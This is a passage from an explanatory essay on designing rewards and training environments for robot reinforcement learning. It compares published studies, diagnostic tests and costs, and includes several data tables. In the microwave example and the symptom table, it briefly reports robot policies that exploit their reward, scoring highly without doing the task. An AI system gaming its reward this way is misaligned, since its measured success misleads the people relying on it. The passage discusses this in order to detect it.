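Nie and colleagues made this kind of comparison on 40 simulated tasks in four groups. All runs on a task used the same frozen pretrained policy, learning algorithm and number of steps. Their progress reward beat the best alternative in each group by 10 to 14 percentage points. The alternatives included the simulator's success-only reward, which has no measurement errors, so the gain over that reward must come from better guidance. However, the progress model had also trained on 200 recorded attempts from each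 group, which gave it information about the tasks that a success flag lacks.

A comparison of rewards can easily change something else by accident. *FIERCE* (2026) reports average success on two real tasks of 92% with its full reward, 85% without its penalty for likely failure, and 83% with Robometer. The Robometer comparison also changed whether the reward model could adapt to the task. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so differences of seven to nine points may be due to chance.

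### Starting the robot near the goal

The designer can test whether search is the problem by starting the plug at the mouth of the socket and leaving the reward unchanged. If the robot learns from there but not from across the table, it needs help finding the socket, such as demonstrations or starting positions that move farther from the socket in stages.

If the robot fails even at the mouth of the socket, with a person judging, the designer should look at the cameras, controls and hardware. One way to check them is to have a person insert the plug using the robot's controls while watching only its camera images. Watching the robot directly would spoil the check. Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend*, the company's 2026 account of its own product, points out that operators may see the scene from another angle and remember things the policy can't.

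Counting the starting policy's successes takes even less effort. If the policy succeeds in 25% of attempts, 11 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If it succeeds in 1%, reaching the same chance takes about 300 attempts, or five hours at one minute per attempt.

Trying a different learning method on the same task can also reveal a search problem. In *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals*, one standard algorithm never succeeded at a simulated ping-pong task for a robot arm, and another succeeded 6.70% of the time. The paper's guided method succeeded 35.78% of the time. The arm was evidently able to do the task at least that often, so its body and controls did not cause the standard algorithms' lower success rates.

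### Comparing the score with the task

A person should also judge the attempts that the reward scores highest. On the microwave task, the policies that earned the most reward from Robo-Dopamine almost never closed the door, and a plot of the reward would not have shown this.

Even a correct measure of success can mislead if the environment changes during training. In one of Humanoid's runs, the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75. The company also runs the frozen starting policy in about 10% of episodes, and that policy's reward had risen just as much, so the increase came from the task becoming easier and not from training.

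Sometimes a robot's behaviour suggests which reward term is responsible. In a webinar that Humanoid published, Kyle Morgenstein of the University of Texas at Austin described humanoids that move with small, stuttering steps. The largest penalty in their training is for falling over, so they learn to prioritise staying upright over everything else.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
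| The reward stays at zero | The robot never succeeds by chance | Start it next to the goal |
| The robot learns next to the goal but not from farther away | Search | Move the start back in stages, or add demonstrations |
| It fails next to the goal even with a person judging | Cameras, controls or hardware | Have a person do the task through the robot's cameras and controls |
| The reward rises but the behaviour doesn't improve | The policy exploits the reward | Have a person judge the highest-scoring attempts |
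| The reward rises for the frozen starting policy too | The objects, lighting or robot changed | Count only the lead over the starting policy |
| The robot stands still or shuffles | A penalty outweighs the reward for trying | Retrain with a smaller penalty |
| It does the early steps of a long task well and the later ones badly | Early failures leave little practice at later steps | Start at a later step and reward it separately |
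| The policy works in simulation but not on the robot | Simulator error | Send both the same commands and compare the motion |
| Identical training runs give very different results | Unstable training | Repeat with several random seeds before changing the reward |

### Designing the rest of the training environment

Park and colleagues argue that reward design gets too much of the attention. They use the term *environment shaping* for any change that makes a training environment easier to learn in. Besides the reward, the term covers what the policy observes, what its actions control, where episodes start, which goals the robot practises, and when an episode ends early. For example, a walking policy often outputs target joint positions, and someone has to choose and tune the controller that turns them into motor torques.

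They measured how much each choice matters on three simulated tasks: handling an object with a robot hand, moving a humanoid, and making the four-legged ANYmal follow commands. In each run, they replaced one tuned choice with a plain version, such as raw motor torques for the actions or the simulator's entire state for the observations. They then scored the policy in an environment without shaping. Higher scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a column.

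| Change | Hand | Humanoid | ANYmal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Plain task reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Raw motor torques | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Unprocessed observations | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| No early endings | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| One starting state | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |
| One goal | 141,155 | Not tested | −2,516 |

The humanoid lost 31% of its score with the plain reward and nearly all of it with raw torques or unprocessed observations. The hand needed its shaped reward, but it also scored zero without early episode endings or varied starting states. Some tuning hurt performance by this measure, since the hand scored more than three times as high when it trained on one goal.

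These results show how much a finished design depends on each part, which may not match how long people spent on that part. Some of the other parts also help with the same problem as a dense reward. Ending episodes early and varying how they start keep an unskilled robot out of hopeless situations and closer to useful ones. Park and colleagues acknowledge that turning intentions into numbers is hard, but their experiment takes the task reward as given, so it leaves that work out.

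Eureka, the language-model search for reward code, was also used to design other parts of the ANYmal environment. The human design scored 0.973. Eureka scored 0.986 when it wrote only the reward, 0.967 when it wrote only the observations and 0.982 when it wrote only the actions. The score fell to 0.196 when it wrote the reward and observations together, and to 0.536 when it wrote the reward and actions together. When it wrote all three, it produced no working code.

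Eureka's good rewards therefore depended on people having already designed the rest of the environment. The parts also interact. On all three of their tasks, Park and colleagues found that improving one part at a time could leave the search stuck at a design that improved only when two to four parts changed together. They used GPT-4, though, and a current model would probably be better at designing the parts together.

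### Resets, simulator errors and data

Park (2025), in *Towards Scalable Robot Learning without Physical Robots*, lists four further obstacles that come with real robots, only one of which is about the reward. Someone has to keep the robot safe, make sure it isn't exploiting the reward, and reset the scene, and the algorithms need so much experience that all this goes on for a long time.

Even with a perfect reward, a person or the robot still has to put the plug back on the table after each attempt. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Find Something You Can't Do* that resetting the scene can be harder for the robot than the task itself. A robot that could restore any scene would already have much of the skill it was training to acquire.

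A simulator resets instantly, but its physics is approximate. Humanoid says its policies now routinely reach 100% success in simulated copies of its workstations. It still trains on real hardware because accurately modelling the grippers, the objects and the contact between them is hard for many different tasks.

*How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) discusses the shortage of robot data. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens (pieces of text), largely from the internet, but there is no comparable public collection of robot recordings. Companies usually need a robot and a person to operate it to make these recordings, and only a fraction turn out to be useful.

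Imitation might make a reward unnecessary if there are enough good demonstrations, but adding more of the same kind doesn't always help. When Luo and colleagues trained a robot to flip an object in a pan, imitation succeeded 47% of the time with 20 demonstrations and 46% with 200, while reinforcement learning reached 100%.

### Success-only rewards for policies that sometimes succeed

If a policy already succeeds sometimes, a success-only reward may be all it needs. This seriously challenges the claim that reward specification is the bottleneck, because such a reward is fairly easy to write and many projects now start from demonstrations or a large pretrained policy.

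Luo and colleagues tested how much demonstrations and live human corrections matter. In every test, the reward was a success classifier, with a small penalty for gripper movements on tasks that involved grasping. Without demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded at any of the three tasks. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, it succeeded 48% of the time at inserting a memory card, never at assembling a car dashboard and always at flipping an object. The full system, which used both, succeeded every time at all three. The reward was therefore good enough, but on the two assembly tasks the robot needed a person's corrections to succeed reliably.

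Across all the tasks, imitation learning had an average success rate of 49.7%, usually with the same amount of human help, and took 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 seconds for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning still required considerable labour, because an operator supervised the robot during training and, on some tasks, also reset the scene by hand.

Amin and colleagues began with π\*0.6, a large policy pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Their training method, called RECAP, works as follows:

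1. The robot attempts the task. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. The system marks an action as good if it improved this prediction by more than a set amount. It marks all human corrections as good.
4. The policy trains on all the attempts, with the marks as an extra input. When the robot works on its own, the system always gives it the "good" mark.

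The prediction network turns one label per attempt into feedback on every action, so it replaces a hand-written dense reward.

On espresso making and mixed laundry, this training more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failures. Success exceeded 90% on every task except mixed laundry. In the test that required a T-shirt's collar to face up, two rounds of 600 attempts raised success to 97% without any corrections. Box assembly improved more slowly. Each round took 960 attempts, 360 of them with corrections, and output fell after the first round before it doubled.

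People still labelled the attempts, made the corrections and reset the scenes. Amin and colleagues call their exploration "largely greedy". The robot finds new solutions only through random variation in its own behaviour or a person's corrections. They consider this reasonable when the starting policy is already fairly good.

Humanoid calls reward design "one of the scaling bottlenecks" of reinforcement learning, and so keeps the reward simple. The robot gains reward for success and loses some for easily detected errors, such as a failed grasp. Excessive force at the wrist ends the attempt, and discounting makes faster success worth more. Reinforcement learning starts from policies trained by imitation.

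| Task | Robot time | Success | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving steel rings to a conveyor | 5 days | 60% to 67% of picks | 291 to 412 rings |
| Handing a bottle to a person | 3 days | 80% to 98% | Up 85% |
| Lifting a tote with both arms | 4 days | 78% to 99% | 122 to 279 totes |

On the ring task, Humanoid used reinforcement learning to train only the picking stage, which was the hard part and allowed an automated reward, and not the move to the conveyor. The whole task still became faster because the company raised the speed at which the robot carries out the policy's commands. It did this in two steps, to 1.5 times the original speed, and at each step reinforcement learning corrected the grasp failures that the higher speed caused. Training on bottles also raised output by 40% for snack cans and 13% for small bags.

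Humanoid is aiming for 99.9% success, which would require a further elevenfold to twentyfold cut in failures on the bottle and tote tasks. It is confident because the training curve on real robots has so far followed a simulated one that went on to reach 100%. The headline figures count days of robot time but exclude the hours staff spent recording demonstrations or looking after the robots.

### Rewarding only the steps that fail

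A success-only reward works less well on long tasks, because the policy gets no reward unless every step succeeds. Suppose a policy completes three steps of a task 95% of the time and the other two 40% of the time, so it finishes the whole task in about 14% of attempts. If it gets better at one weak step, it usually still gets no reward, because the other weak step still fails 60% of the time.

Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, reward each weak step of a task separately. A person watches the pretrained policy, identifies the steps that often fail and writes a success condition for each. The pretrained policy stays fixed, and small extra networks learn to correct its actions only during those steps. Because each step lasts 3 to 15 seconds and the robot already succeeds more than a quarter of the time, it gets frequent rewards.

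After 29 minutes of practice, success at moving a cable from one router to another rose from 50% to 95%, measured over 20 test attempts. After 17 minutes of practice, the share of LEGO bricks sorted in time rose from 54% to 82%. Success at putting two earbuds in their case quadrupled. The paper's summary reports a rise from 32% to 61% for earbuds and bricks together. This matches the average of the brick figures and a rise from 10% to 40% for earbuds, so it mixes partly and fully completed tasks.

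Three earlier methods used the same amount of robot time, and people labelled the results. Two did not clearly improve on the starting policy on average, and the third ended up worse. Even a good pretrained policy may therefore need more than a reward for finishing the whole task. But the methods also differed in where the robot practised and how they changed the policy, so the separate rewards may not explain the whole gain.

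Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra turned the person's success conditions into programs that judged most of the attempts. These programs could query a VLM about the camera images, and they supplied every reward for the brick and cable tasks. On the earbud task, a person checked the labels, because an earbud in its slot looks the same as one resting on the case until the gripper lets go. People also reset the scene when the robot couldn't, for example by pulling a seated earbud back out.

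### Letting a model judge and choose the next task

Fang and colleagues avoid most resets by leaving the scene as it is after each attempt. A VLM then identifies which of eight tasks are possible from a picture of the workspace. If the robot has just put a cube in a bowl, it can practise taking the cube out. The system chooses tasks with a low recent success rate more often, and is seven times as likely to choose one with 30% success as one with 90%. The VLM classifies each attempt as a success or failure by comparing pictures from before and after.

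In a six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts without human labels. A person had to restore the scene 30 times, about once every 12 minutes. Average success over the eight tasks, judged separately by people, rose from 55% to 71.9%. The robot still failed more than a quarter of the time, but training took hours instead of days and covered eight tasks at once. People had also recorded demonstrations, listed the tasks and specified which scenes allow each one.

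Fang and colleagues assume that the pretrained policy already has some skill at every task. *Venture* (2026) deals with tasks where such a policy never or almost never succeeds. On those tasks, the robot faces the same exploration problem as one trained from scratch, and it must also keep its existing skills while it explores.

### Moving the practice into simulation

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (2026), Vedder expects robot learning to develop as language models did. Language models first learned by imitating text, and later by reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics and coding. Vedder argues that robot policies are still at the imitation stage, and that people can't keep correcting them by hand until they are reliable on each new task. Vedder proposes doing reinforcement learning in a traditional simulator and carrying the results back to real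 robots.

Training in simulation would remove physical resets and make failed attempts much less of a problem. *F4R* (2026) provides some support for this approach. It reconstructs a real robot's failures in simulation, trains the policy there and returns it to the robot. Success in unfamiliar conditions reached 90%, 18.75 percentage points higher than imitation learning with the same budget. Part of the gain may come from the method's training on a mixture of simulated and real data before reinforcement learning begins.

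The comparison with language models also supports the claim that rewards are the bottleneck. Reinforcement learning helped language models with mathematics and code, where a program can often check the answer. According to slides from a Stanford course, the method has succeeded because of well-specified rewards and evaluation that scales. A simulator can provide both for putting a plug in a socket, but less easily for folding a shirt or driving a car that has to give way. Vedder's proposal therefore needs many more success tests, written by people or language models, as well as simulators with better physics.

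### Which costs each approach lowers

These approaches differ in how they affect the work of saying what is wanted, measuring it and making it learnable.

| Approach | Saying what is wanted | Measuring it | Making it learnable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and live corrections (Luo and colleagues) | Little change | About five minutes of example images per task | Much easier, at the cost of an operator's time |
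| Pretrained policy with human labels (Amin and colleagues) | Somewhat easier, since raters can apply unwritten standards | A person for every attempt | Much easier if the policy sometimes succeeds |
| Simple reward on real hardware (Humanoid) | Easier, with one general form for all tasks | Automatic for picking | Much easier, but takes days of robot time |
| Separate rewards for weak steps (Su and colleagues) | More work, with a condition for each weak step | Mostly automatic | Much easier, even on long tasks |
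| VLM as judge (Fang and colleagues) | A short instruction for each task | Automatic, with the VLM's errors | Easier if the policy has some skill |
| Simulation (Vedder) | Little change | Easy for rigid objects, hard for cloth and liquids | Cheap attempts, once someone has built the scene |

The largest reductions in effort come from making the reward something a robot can learn from, and most of them depend on a starting policy that already succeeds sometimes. Measuring success is also getting easier, except where camera images don't show whether the robot succeeded.

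Specifying the desired outcome is the part that has changed least. Most of the success conditions check that an object ended up in the right place. Humanoid added its force limit because heavy loads and round-the-clock training could damage its robots, and the robots learned to trigger it less often. But a force sensor in the wrist wouldn't detect a problem if a robot gently set a tote down on someone's glasses.
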